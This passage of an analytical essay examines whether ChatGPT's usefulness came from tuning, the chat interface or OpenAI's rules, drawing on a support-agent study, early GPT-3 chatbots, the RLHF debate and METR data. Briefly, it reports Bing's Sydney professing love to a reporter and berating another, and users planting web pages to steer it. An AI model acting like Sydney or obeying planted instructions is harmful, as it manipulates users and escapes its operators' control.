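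This is interesting but weak evidence. Agents saved more time during failures than the 10 to 15 per cent they saved when the tool was working, and it's hard to believe that they did better without it. The chats during failures were probably different from the others. The estimates also vary widely, from no saving five months after an agent got the tool to almost eight minutes a chat after six months.

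The tool also seemed to make the job more pleasant. Customers' messages became more positive, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by nearly a quarter. Among agents in their first six months, the share who left fell from 25 per cent to about 15 per cent.

That last result, on agents leaving, needs the most caution. An agent can leave only once, so the researchers couldn't compare people with their own earlier records, as they did for speed. The company may also have given the tool to agents it expected to stay. The starting figure is also surprisingly high. The appendix defines it as a monthly rate, which would mean that fewer than one in five newcomers stay six months. By comparison, the researchers cite an industry estimate that 60 per cent of agents leave in a year. Seasonal work may explain some of the difference.

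### Two years before the public knew

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, this company had been using its GPT-3 tool widely for nearly two years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data on the tool end in June 2021, but they posted the first version of their paper on 24 April 2023, almost five months after ChatGPT's launch. The Japan Times (2023) reported the result that day and called it the first measurement outside the lab of what generative AI tools do for work. The final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

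So in November 2022, an outsider looking for measurements of GPT-3's effect on ordinary jobs would not have found this one. The company's managers could have noticed an improvement long before, because they already tracked chat length and the share of problems solved. We can therefore learn very little about how useful GPT-3 products were from the lack of evidence published before ChatGPT.

One good result doesn't show what the typical company got from GPT-3 in 2021. There may have been other successes, and also failures, that nobody published. The researchers worked with the tool's supplier, and a supplier whose product had failed would have had less reason to let economists study it.

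The late publication also made the finding easy to misread. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, described the tool in 2023 as "similar to ChatGPT". CBS News more accurately called it "a custom-built tool powered by OpenAI's GPT technology". The assistant suggested what support agents could say next in a conversation they were already having, much as Copilot suggested the next lines of code to programmers. Agents didn't ask it questions or give it tasks, as ChatGPT's users do.

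The study supports the claim that usefulness began before ChatGPT, but not that it rose steadily. Agents' speed jumped in their first month with the tool, rose slightly in the second and then stayed level. The supplier updated the model during the rollout, yet agents who started later, with newer versions, gained about as much in their first month as earlier starters. These few months of data show little about 2020 to 2022 as a whole, but they give no sign that the product itself was becoming more useful.

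### A model already tuned on dialogue

This case could also support the view that tuning made the difference in ChatGPT. The supplier had trained GPT-3 on conversations and then on what makes a good reply. An untuned GPT-3 could have continued a support chat plausibly, but it would have had little information about the company's software, and nothing in its training would have favoured a good agent's replies over a bad one's. The tuning therefore probably mattered a lot, but no agents were given an untuned version, so the study can't show how much of the 15 per cent came from tuning.

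Besides bringing out abilities that GPT-3 already had, the tuning also taught it solutions to problems with this particular software, which were in the training chats. It was narrower than OpenAI's later chat tuning. The model learned to draft messages for one company's support staff, who checked them before customers saw them, while OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to answer almost any request directly.

Instruction-tuned models were available through OpenAI's API long before ChatGPT and caused no sudden change for the public. The same is true of training on dialogue, which seems to have been useful in one company's support centres in 2020. Someone who believes ChatGPT brought a sudden jump in usefulness could still argue that the jump came from tuning ChatGPT to handle requests of every kind.

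### How far the result extends

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their result to other jobs and AI systems. They studied one tool in one occupation at one firm, whose products and customer questions were fairly stable. The work also suited a language model unusually well. Half of all chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access, and 16 subjects covered more than 90 per cent. The company had huge numbers of written conversations with known outcomes. Few workplaces have such good training data, and in many jobs a mistake would be harder to catch before it did harm.

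But repetition was only part of the explanation. The tool shortened chats about fairly uncommon problems by 14 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the most common ones. Even a new agent probably knows how to handle a common problem like resetting a password. The tool helped most with problems for which the model had enough training examples but an individual agent had too little experience.

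Other customer-service teams may not see the same gain. *Generative AI in Action (2026)*, a study of field experiments at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but didn't improve how problems were resolved, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents. The American results were similar in some ways, since agents there didn't solve a clearly larger share of problems either, and the best of them gained almost nothing. But the American company's chats were long and technical, so there was a lot of time to save. A similar tool could easily save much less time in shorter, simpler conversations.

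## Chatbots built on GPT-3 before ChatGPT

The support assistant wrote drafts for a trained agent to check. Other products let the public chat with GPT-3 directly, in a window much like ChatGPT's but without OpenAI's later chat tuning. These products come closest to showing what a chat window could do on its own.

### Project December and Samantha

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer in California, wrote the chat website Project December in August 2020. He began with GPT-2. Fagone's *The Jessica Simulation* (2021), a San Francisco Chronicle feature, reports that a Twitter follower then sent him a GPT-3 beta login that he wasn't supposed to have. The site therefore opened to the public without OpenAI's review.

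Rohrer did no training; a user created a character by writing an introductory paragraph and one sample of how the character talked. Rohrer's software put these at the top of the text, which then grew with each turn, as AI Dungeon's stories did. The site's best-known character, Samantha, was a friendly companion based on the AI assistant in the film *Her*. Rohrer told CodeNewbie, a podcast for programmers, that a villain who wanted to destroy humanity ran on the same model and differed only in the opening text.

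GPT-3 often went on to write the user's next line, and Rohrer's code filtered that out. The code also blocked replies that exactly repeated the character's or the user's last line, since repetition led to more repetition, as it did in Jasper's editor.

Some of the coherence that people noticed in these bots came from the chat format, with no change to the model. GPT-3 could drift off the subject in longer text. Rohrer's example was a recipe for banana cream pie that might start sensibly and end with grinding up a mouse. In a chat, the user steps in every couple of sentences and brings the text back to the subject.

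In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, made a character from the old text messages of his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. He talked to it through the night, cried, and months later said it had helped him feel better. The bot also called her sister "our daughter" and made up nicknames she had never had. Barbeau forgave these mistakes because his fiancée had been confused in her last illness. Another user who tried the same thing with a dead relative got worse replies, and Barbeau himself had been disappointed by *Samantha*, which he found too clingy. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*, a scholarly comparison, argues that Project December emphasized the strangeness of its text and invited players to interpret it. People who want help with a practical task, such as filling in a tax form, won't excuse strange replies so readily.

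An account cost $5 and came with 1,000 credits. A hundred credits bought roughly 100 replies from GPT-2 but only about 16 from GPT-3, or three cents per GPT-3 reply. When a character's credits ran out, it "died" and the chat ended. Like Latitude, Rohrer paid for the whole prompt at every turn. Three cents covered about 500 tokens at Davinci's list price, so replies in a long chat could cost him more than he charged.

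OpenAI eventually noticed the site. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead*, the company required Rohrer to stop users from building their own characters, filter sensitive topics and monitor conversations. He refused to monitor conversations because he considered it a gross violation of privacy. AI Dungeon's players had rebelled over the same issue a few months earlier. On 1 September 2021 he tweeted that he had received "Samantha's death sentence", Futurism reported. OpenAI told him he could no longer use its technology, according to NDTV. By then he had also connected the site to GPT-J, an openly available model. Rohrer mentioned one user who had made about 125 characters, but did not say how many users there were in total.

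### Emerson and Replika

Quickchat, a start-up, offered a GPT-3 chatbot called Emerson through Telegram and its own app. Educative's *AI-Driven Chat Experience with Quickchat* describes Emerson as having broad general knowledge, including access to information more recent than GPT-3's training data, which makes it sound more like ChatGPT than Samantha was. Posmyk (2020), who was selling the product, argued in *AI Chat bot technology isn't there yet*, a post on Quickchat's site, that earlier chatbots had failed as soon as a user left the script and that GPT-3 had fixed this. It is unclear how many people used Emerson or on what terms OpenAI allowed it.

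Replika, a companion app in which people chat with a character they have named, was much bigger. Its maker, Luka, joined the GPT-3 beta in 2020. Fedorenko's *How we gave up the OpenAI API* (2021), a talk in Russian by a Replika employee, shows the kind of prompt the company used. The prompt introduced a dialogue between two people, gave a few lines labelled "Person A" and "Person B", and ended with the next speaker's label so that GPT-3 would write that person's line.

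Fedorenko thought the replies were excellent. But Replika had to pay for them, couldn't get at the model to experiment, and had to follow OpenAI's terms of use. So it replaced GPT-3 with GPT-2, in steps:

- It fine-tuned GPT-2 on conversations from Twitter.
- It took the replies GPT-3 had already given to Replika's users and kept those that users had upvoted.
- It trained GPT-2 on these as well, and moved up to the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters.

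Fedorenko reports that users upvoted a larger share of the new model's replies than of those from OpenAI's model, although the new model had less than 1 per cent of GPT-3's parameters. The claim comes from the company that built the new model, and upvotes from users who want a kind word are a poor guide to whether replies are correct. The result is still remarkable, because Replika had tuned a weak model on dialogue and people's preferences, a cruder form of what OpenAI later did for ChatGPT, and users apparently preferred it to an untuned model over 100 times the size. *Replika*, an archived web page that says the app was running on GPT-2 by February 2022, had argued that a chatbot needed at least 100 billion parameters.

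Fedorenko reports that Replika had more than 10 million registered users and more than 10 million messages a day. *Bots Don't Need Social Distancing*, an article from around the time of the switch to GPT-3, reports that hundreds of thousands of users sent an average of 70 messages each per day. At that rate, 10 million messages would come from about 140,000 people, so most registered users can't have been chatting on a typical day. Replika's popularity is also weak evidence of GPT-3's usefulness, because the app was three years old and had its biggest surge in April 2020, two months before OpenAI opened the API.

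### What OpenAI allowed

From the start, one of the questions in OpenAI's review of applications was how open-ended each one was. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) dates the later revisions:

- 26 February 2021: OpenAI made clear that it didn't permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts.
- 12 March 2021: It added detailed requirements for uses that it judged case by case.
- 15 November 2021: It revised its lists of disallowed and almost always approved uses. Three days later it dropped the waitlist but kept the review, as AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reported.
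- 7 June 2022: It reorganised the rules by category of application.
- 25 October 2022: Developers could launch as soon as they had submitted an application, provided they followed the policies.
- 9 November 2022: They no longer had to register applications at all.

The changelog doesn't mention chatbots, so the wording of OpenAI's rules here comes from *Safety guidance*, an undated thread on its developer forum. The developer of an open-ended chatbot called Raven asked about the rules, and someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that "today open-ended chatbots are a disallowed use case". The developer then quoted the guidelines, which were slightly less strict. They prohibited flirtatious and sexual bots, and held friendship bots with open-ended topics to a "very high bar". OpenAI occasionally approved other social chatbots if the developer could reliably confine them to fixed topics.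 The two versions differ little in practice, since a bot confined to fixed topics isn't a general chatbot.

Narrow products were much easier to get approved. In *Exploring GPT-3*, Tingiris (2021) told developers they could not know before the review whether OpenAI would allow an application. But he said his own sample application, which answered questions from a prepared file, fell under "almost-always approvable".

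Developers also worried about limits on API use. Raven sent at least a dozen requests to the API for every chat message, and its developer expected this alone to prevent approval for commercial use. Another developer had heard that extra requests were acceptable if they improved the answer. The limit seems to have been meant to prevent runaway scripts and bills, but a small firm couldn't be sure of that before building.

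A forum answer in *Is it allowed if I use the API* gives OpenAI's reasons for these rules, which were that people might become attached to a bot, misuse it, or ask it for medical or legal advice. Rohrer recalled that OpenAI's examples included a bot telling a depressed user to commit suicide and a user asking a bot whom to vote for. He thought the voting example was silly. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one developer complained that a rule change had disqualified his application halfway through development. Another had built a general-knowledge bot on GPT-3 without a content filter. It gave good answers about where to go in Hawaii, but when he asked whether certain racist words were racist, it said they weren't.

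### Altman's ten months

In January 2023, an interviewer asked Sam Altman why ChatGPT had surprised people so much. He answered that the model had been in OpenAI's API for about ten months beforehand, and that "I sort of thought someone was going to just build it" (StrictlyVC, *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview*, 2023, transcript). He believed people wanted to have a dialogue with these models. OpenAI kept telling developers this, but they "wouldn't quite do it", so OpenAI eventually did it itself.

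A commenter on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had long disallowed most interesting uses of chatbots. Rohrer had made the same complaint in 2021. OpenAI required him to remove GPT-3 from the chatbot he had built.

I think the reply is right about 2021, but I'm less sure it is right about 2022. Altman's ten months began at the end of January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT the default. Rohrer lost his access five months before that, and the forum threads are undated. OpenAI still required approval until late October 2022, but it rewrote its categories in June and may have become more willing to approve chatbots. Altman may also have privately encouraged developers whom the published rules would have put off.

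The phrase "the model" is also imprecise, because developers had a close relative of ChatGPT without OpenAI's dialogue training. If that relative was good enough, as Altman implies, then a product was missing rather than the dialogue training.

### Why none of them became large

Lack of publicity seems to explain only part of why chatbots built on GPT-3 didn't grow more. By February 2021, GPT-3 had "captured the public's imagination" more than any AI since AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why GPT-3 is the best and worst of AI right now* (2021). One of the chatbots, Project December, got a long newspaper feature but lost its access to GPT-3 soon afterwards. Still, few people had heard of any particular chatbot, and a start-up couldn't count on the attention that OpenAI's own name would attract.

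Weak models are a more plausible explanation. If it were right, people would have tried the bots, found that they lost track of the conversation, and left. Rohrer's bots did lose track, because they had a short memory like AI Dungeon's. He said that one would usually remember a user's name for a few sentences but not ten minutes later. Yet Replika kept a large audience on a far weaker model, and Barbeau kept coming back for months, so this flaw evidently didn't stop people from using a companion. It would matter more in an assistant, but the bots of 2020 and 2021 provide little evidence about that because hardly anybody was using them to get work done. It also wasn't obvious that people would use a chatbot that way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled that even ChatGPT's early testers didn't know what to ask it, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity*.

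Price can explain why there was no free GPT-3 chatbot for everyone, but not why there was no successful paid one. Rohrer and Replika both rationed their bots or moved to cheaper models, as would be expected if price was an obstacle. Suppose 100,000 people each got 20 replies a day, and each reply used 1,000 tokens including the conversation so far. That would cost $120,000 a day at Davinci's original price, and $40,000 after the cut of September 2022. No small company could afford to give that away. But at Rohrer's three cents a reply, 20 replies a day came to $18 a month, far less than Jasper's customers paid. Barbeau's first conversation, which stretched over ten hours with breaks for sleep, used about $2.25 of credits.

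OpenAI's rules supply the missing explanation, at least for 2021. If they were the reason, general chatbots would have appeared only where OpenAI wasn't monitoring use, and would have shrunk or changed supplier once it was. Project December fits this closely. Replika fits in part, since the terms of use were one of its developer's three complaints. Emerson fits poorly, because it could discuss any subject and stayed available on GPT-3, which suggests that some general chatbots could satisfy the rules.

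OpenAI's rules and the price of GPT-3 probably explain most of why no chatbot built on it became popular in 2021, so the lack of one is poor evidence that the model wasn't good enough. The case is less clear for 2022. Instruction-tuned models were better suited to an assistant, the price fell in September, and OpenAI stopped requiring prior approval five weeks before it launched ChatGPT, which left outside firms very little time to build a rival. To find out whether the dialogue tuning was needed, someone would have had to run a free, general chatbot on text-davinci-002 in the summer of 2022, with OpenAI's permission and a great deal of money.

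## What changed when ChatGPT launched

OpenAI could afford to run a free, general chatbot and didn't need anyone's permission. But when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it released the chat page with a newly tuned model, so the launch couldn't show whether text-davinci-002 would have been good enough for such a chatbot. Anyone who had last used GPT-3 in 2020 would have found several other changes too. Some were new that day, but API customers had already had paid access to others for months.

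| What ChatGPT offered | When API customers first had it |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | January 2021 in beta, and by default from January 2022 |
| Sign-up without a waitlist | 18 November 2021 |
| A GPT-3.5 base model | 15 March 2022 |
| RLHF with a reward model | 28 November 2022, if Scale's account is right |
| Training on general dialogue | Not before ChatGPT |
| A chat page run by OpenAI | Not before ChatGPT |
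| Use without charge | Only in the first months of the 2020 beta |
| A longer memory | Unclear |

The stronger base model, GPT-3.5, had been on sale for eight and a half months, but developers knew it as text-davinci-002, which sounds like a small revision of GPT-3's Davinci. AIwire (2022) described GPT-3.5 as a previously unannounced update. The public therefore heard about a new generation of models and a new chatbot at the same time, and could easily credit the chatbot with improvements that were already in the API.

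It is harder to say whether full RLHF was new with ChatGPT. text-davinci-003 already had it, but that model came out only two days earlier. Nobody could have built and launched much with it in that time, so for practical purposes the public got full RLHF and dialogue training together.

The dialogue training was new. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Jan Leike says the raters were looking for a model that, among other things, asked a follow-up question when a request was unclear, identified itself as an AI, and refused some tasks.

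If a user types "Why won't it print?", an instruction-tuned model might list ten common printer faults. By Leike's criteria, a rater should prefer a reply that asks which printer it is and what happens when the user presses the button. Raters also ranked replies containing "As a language model trained by OpenAI" highly, so the line became more common even though no one at OpenAI had told the model to say it.

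The same training also taught the model to refuse some requests. On launch day, MIT Technology Review (2022) reported that ChatGPT wouldn't answer questions about individual people. Refusing many requests makes a model less useful to the people making them, but much easier to offer to the public. OpenAI had previously limited outside developers' chatbots to narrow topics, and now the model itself enforced some restrictions by refusing requests.

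Outsiders could only guess how much text ChatGPT could take into account. *My Dinner with ChatGPT*, a blog post, estimates about 2,048 tokens, the length of a four-page essay, while one user's experiment suggested 8,192. The lower figure is about twice what AI Dungeon sent to GPT-3, and the higher one about eight times. Some of the difference from earlier chatbots was due to who paid. At Davinci's price that autumn, sending 2,048 tokens cost about four cents per reply, more than Project December had charged its users per reply.

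### What tuning had done before ChatGPT

The cleanest evidence that tuning matters is still the InstructGPT result of early 2022, in which labellers preferred a small tuned model to the full GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues tuned GPT-3 itself, so a better base model can't explain the preference. But the tuning included both human demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and the task was to carry out written requests, not to act as an assistant in a long conversation.

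Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closer to isolating RLHF, because they share a base model and both learned from human ratings.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate top-rated answers. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, this kind of training raises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{top-rated}}\log \pi(y\mid x).$$

For text-davinci-003, OpenAI scored the model's fresh answers with a reward model, $r$. In its usual form, this training raises

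$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big).$$

The first term is the average predicted rating of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for drifting too far from $\pi_0$, the model as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

If a model answers a complaint politely nine times and rudely once, imitation training uses the polite answers and discards the rude one, so the model gets no direct signal about what to avoid. Reinforcement learning gives the rude answer a low score and makes it less likely. RLHF should therefore change a model's worst answers more than its typical ones.

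The comparison is still imperfect. OpenAI warned that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so the later model may have had better data as well as a different training method. Some of the top-rated answers that text-davinci-002 imitated may also have come from an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. In that case, text-davinci-002 would have indirectly gained some of RLHF's effects, and the comparison would understate them.

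People who used both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 found the newer model modestly better. Karhade, in *ChatGPT*, thought it wrote better, with improved grammar and formatting. Another user found it slightly better on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Someone who had worked with the API most days for a year saw a "step-change in quality" between the original Davinci and text-davinci-002, and a much less clear gain after that. Instruction tuning may explain the earlier jump, but text-davinci-002 also had a newer base model, so the cause is uncertain. This account does suggest that, for an experienced developer, the biggest improvement of these years came in March 2022, without the public noticing.

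### What the people who built ChatGPT thought

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, said in March 2023 that its raw capabilities on standard benchmarks "don't actually differ substantially" from those of OpenAI's earlier models. He thought it was easier to use because it was better at inferring what people meant and they could go back and forth with it to get what they wanted. Leike agreed that the model wasn't fundamentally more capable, and added that the same basic models had been on the API for "almost a year", which slightly overstates how long GPT-3.5 had been available.

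Schulman was comparing ChatGPT with its immediate predecessors, so he wasn't claiming that models hadn't improved since 2020. He gave no scores. If he was right, the launch hardly changed what models could do but made them much easier to use, which is roughly what people mean when they say that tuning unlocked something. Liam Fedus credited the new training data, saying that the conversational data had "a big positive impact". This is the most direct statement from inside OpenAI that dialogue training mattered. But he didn't say what OpenAI had measured, and people may rate conversations much higher without getting much more work done.

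None of them claimed to know why ChatGPT had spread so fast. Leike said they didn't understand it. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, thought people at OpenAI spent so much time with these models that they forgot how surprising the models could be to others.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman said that OpenAI had about 200 people testing ChatGPT before its release and had to pay them to use it. He said anyone who looked closely could find signs that people wanted the product, but from a distance it didn't look that way. His "prediction error", he said, was not expecting so many people to love GPT-3.5.

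Brockman's colleagues had remembered the testing more fondly. Schulman said that testers' impressions were positive, and Fedus that the private beta had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy the product. Both accounts can be true, since testers may like something and still not open it unprompted, and companies often pay testers to work through set tasks. Brockman was also looking back almost four years, and may have exaggerated the contrast between 200 paid testers and a billion users because it made a better story.

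Still, the testing casts doubt on the idea that ChatGPT's usefulness was obvious from the model itself. The testers used a dialogue-tuned model in a chat format for free, yet their response didn't prepare OpenAI for what followed. The public launch added many more people and a way for them to learn from each other. Schulman recalled his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots in the days after the release. If one person in 100 finds a use that others would want to copy, 200 testers will find two such uses, while a million people will find 10,000 and post many of them online.

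Brockman's other explanation is that OpenAI's staff were comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, which had finished training in about August 2022. Once they had used GPT-4, they saw only flaws in the older model. Futurism reported that Sam Altman called ChatGPT a "terrible product". Brockman thought of the launch as a way to get OpenAI's servers ready for GPT-4, which he was sure would change the world. By his account, OpenAI expected the jump in public interest to come four months later, from GPT-4.

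### Was it RLHF?

The best-known argument about what caused ChatGPT's success took place on the Alignment Forum in early 2023. Paul Christiano had led OpenAI's team for tuning language models on human feedback (RLHF) until he left at the start of 2021. He had done this work for the sake of AI safety, and he was now defending it against the charge that it had mostly made AI more profitable. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

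Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's launch. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to it. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment.

In his reply, Christiano put other differences first. He said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, instead of offering a model for developers to build on, and had made it easy to access. He added that people hadn't appreciated how good GPT-3 already was, or how much models had improved since, so they were astonished when they tried one.

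The first difference is chat tuning. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about reinforcement learning, but much less about whether training a model as a conversational assistant helped. Christiano guessed that supervised training on good dialogues would have worked about as well as reinforcement learning, but he did not argue that chat tuning hardly mattered.

Habryka thought this was the likely crux. He expected that writing enough good dialogues would have taken far more work than ranking answers, and that supervised training would have given OpenAI less control, especially over controversial replies, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that demonstrations give a developer finer control over behaviour, though he accepted that models trained only on demonstrations were somewhat worse. He thought earlier chatbots had failed because their underlying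 models were much weaker.

Christiano has the better evidence on the narrow point about RLHF, since the base model had changed too and users found only a modest gain from text-davinci-003. But his view of supervised training is still a guess, because nobody outside OpenAI could compare ChatGPT with a version trained on the same dialogues without reinforcement learning. It is a better guess than an outsider's, since he had worked on RLHF and had seen more of these models than most people.

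Habryka also argued that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. If so, OpenAI's safety researchers could claim more of the credit, or the blame, for what RLHF achieved. But that claim about other labs seems to be wrong. MIT Technology Review's launch report compares ChatGPT with Sparrow, a model that DeepMind had revealed in September 2022 and had also trained on human feedback. DeepMind didn't release Sparrow, so the public couldn't judge it for themselves. Sparrow may have been a worse assistant than ChatGPT, but it shows that a lab could train a chatbot this way and cause no sensation if it kept the chatbot private.

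### A gap between perception and reality

Christiano's broader explanation was a large gap between what language models could do and what people thought they could do. He argued that this gap would have closed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. Brockman's later account supports him on the timing. GPT-4 already existed when ChatGPT launched, and OpenAI planned to release it in March 2023 whether or not the chatbot caught on.

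Some well-informed people had underestimated the models too. One LessWrong user who forecasts AI progress had tried Davinci, text-davinci-002 and, for a few days, text-davinci-003. When he asked GPT-3 for dialogue, its replies were often incoherent or full of stock phrases. ChatGPT convinced him that the underlying model had been much better than he thought and that he had been bad at prompting it. His account is good evidence that people's perception of the models lagged behind their ability. It also supports the view that usefulness jumped with ChatGPT, since even someone who had experimented with the earlier models needed a tuned model to see what the underlying one could do.

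As evidence that the market was already moving, Christiano mentioned that start-ups were raising money at billion-dollar valuations and that applications of language models were making "hundreds of millions of dollars". The products with published figures add up to somewhat less, roughly $140 million a year. Jasper's run rate was at most $80 million in 2022 and Copy.ai's about $11 million, and 400,000 Copilot subscribers paying $10 a month would add $48 million a year. Smaller products and OpenAI's own sales could make up the difference, so he may well have been right, but the total was small compared with the investment he and Habryka were discussing.

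Jasper had far fewer users than ChatGPT and attracted much less excitement, so Habryka doubted that it had made a huge difference. But he was estimating what had drawn investment into AI, and a product can be very useful to 70,000 marketers without impressing investors as much as a chatbot with 100 million users does. His remark is therefore weak evidence about whether Jasper's customers got less out of GPT-3 than people later got out of ChatGPT.

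Habryka and Christiano ended up close on the size of the effect. Habryka was counting all spending on AI by large technology companies as well as start-ups, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of that, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree. They didn't settle how much of the effect was due to RLHF.

Christiano had also argued in the original post that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change when they found out. On this view, models can improve steadily while their visible usefulness jumps, and the jump is larger the longer the improvement stays hidden.

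### Talking to text-davinci-002

One commenter on Christiano's post thought most of the excitement about ChatGPT came from its convenient and free interface, and that a journalist or investor would have been about as impressed by a chatbot built from imitation and clever prompts. If the chat page and the price explained all of the excitement, people who already had access to text-davinci-002 should have found ChatGPT unremarkable, which is roughly what he expected.

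Two people who had used the earlier models replied that this was wrong. One had used text-davinci-002 several times to generate dialogue, including in small-scale Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. He found the results unimpressive. He tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and quickly felt that it was qualitatively better at dialogue, though he admitted that his earlier prompts might have been poor. The other had spent the previous month experimenting with GPT-3 and found the two interfaces about equally convenient. He thought the major change was that ChatGPT stayed coherent for longer.

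Another developer got much more out of text-davinci-002. He connected it to a phone number with about 100 lines of code, wrote a prompt presenting the exchange as text messages between two friends, and sent the last 100 messages with each request. His non-technical friends knew they were writing to an AI but held full conversations with it, some for over an hour. The prompt was as simple as the ones Replika had used in 2020. So the older model could hold a conversation if somebody set it up properly and paid to include a long message history, at least for friendly chat.

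The few people who tested both models on problems did so very informally. One described two boys throwing rocks at the same window at the same time, and asked text-davinci-002 whether the window would still have shattered if one of them hadn't thrown. He reported that text-davinci-002 gave nonsense answers half the time, while ChatGPT handled such questions well. Someone else later tried that puzzle and a similar one on text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and a chat model that OpenAI had since added to the API. All three models got the same puzzle right and the same one wrong. Two puzzles are too few to settle the comparison, and the public evidence on it is generally this limited.

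These reports make it hard to believe that the interface alone explains what changed. Two people who were used to the older models and already had access to them noticed a difference in the conversation itself. Their reports don't show whether it came from the dialogue data, RLHF or a longer memory, and the phone experiment suggests that memory and a decent prompt could account for part of it.

### Bing's chatbot

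In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, and the argument about RLHF started again. The chatbot, called Sydney internally, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and kept returning to the subject. It also berated a Washington Post reporter who planned to publish their conversation, according to neonvagabond.xyz's *Should GPT exist?*.

Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney provided the missing comparison between RLHF and the next best method, which had produced something no company could sell. Internet trolls had by then spent months trying to make ChatGPT misbehave, with much less embarrassing results.

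Others doubted that the lack of reinforcement learning was to blame. One commenter agreed with Branwen that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, but pointed out that text-davinci-002 didn't repeat itself the way Sydney did, even though OpenAI had also trained it without full RLHF. That would suggest the problem was poor data or poor training. Sydney could also search the web, and users were trying to plant pages there that would steer it. Habryka thought the data explanation plausible but was sceptical, and offered to bet that Microsoft couldn't fix the chatbot with supervised training alone.

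Since the claim about Sydney's training was a guess, the episode is weak evidence for RLHF in particular, but it is better evidence that a strong model and a chat window are not enough. OpenAI said that Bing ran on one of its "next-generation" models, which Microsoft later confirmed was GPT-4. Sydney therefore had a more capable base than ChatGPT, but it behaved so badly that within days Microsoft limited the length of its conversations.

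Another commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly and does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. That fits the small gain users saw in text-davinci-003 and, if Branwen guessed right, the trouble with Sydney. If the commenter is right, RLHF mattered in November 2022 mainly because it let OpenAI release a general chatbot to the public, which it had stopped other companies from doing for two years.

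## Five measures before and after ChatGPT

If RLHF mattered mainly because it let OpenAI release a general chatbot to the public, the number of users should have jumped when ChatGPT launched, while the models' ability kept rising much as before. The published figures roughly fit this pattern.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Did the trend break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ability: length of software task a model completes half the time | GPT-3 (2020): 9 seconds; GPT-3.5 (March 2022): 36 seconds | GPT-4 (March 2023): about 3.5 minutes | No clear break |
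| Gain per use | Support agents: 15% more problems solved per hour; Copilot: 56% less time on one task | Copilot: 26% more pull requests; a later trial: tasks done 21% faster | No trend to compare with |
| Users of the largest product | 1 to 2 million | 30 to 100 million after two months | Yes |
| Share of code or text written | Python functions in the US: about 0% in 2020, 5% in 2022; complaints, press releases and job adverts: 0 to 3%, all of it possibly false alarms | Python functions in the US: about 30% in late 2024; complaints, press releases and job adverts: 6 to 24% in the second half of 2023 | Code: faster growth, in several jumps; text: yes, after a delay of some months |
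| Revenue (run rate) | $44.5 million at the end of 2021, at most $130 million in late 2022 | $1.6 to 2 billion at the end of 2023 | Yes, by about 1 to 4 years |

### Ability

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take many hours. The researchers timed people on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each one, and fitted the curve

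$$p_{\text{success}}=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $\beta$ sets how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When $t=h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the length of task that the model completes half the time, which METR calls the 50 per cent time horizon.

*AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's data, gives time horizons of 2.4 seconds for GPT-2, 8.9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36.3 seconds for GPT-3.5. METR (2026) puts GPT-4's at about three and a half minutes, using a revised set of tasks on which it didn't test the older models.

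If the horizon had kept growing at its rate from GPT-2 to GPT-3, it would have reached about 2.6 minutes by GPT-4's release in March 2023. GPT-4 was less than four months ahead of that trend. Kwa and colleagues' trend, in which the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, would put it slightly behind. Neither comparison shows a break, although the last step alone could suggest one, because the horizon grew fourfold in the 22 months from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and then nearly sixfold in the following year.

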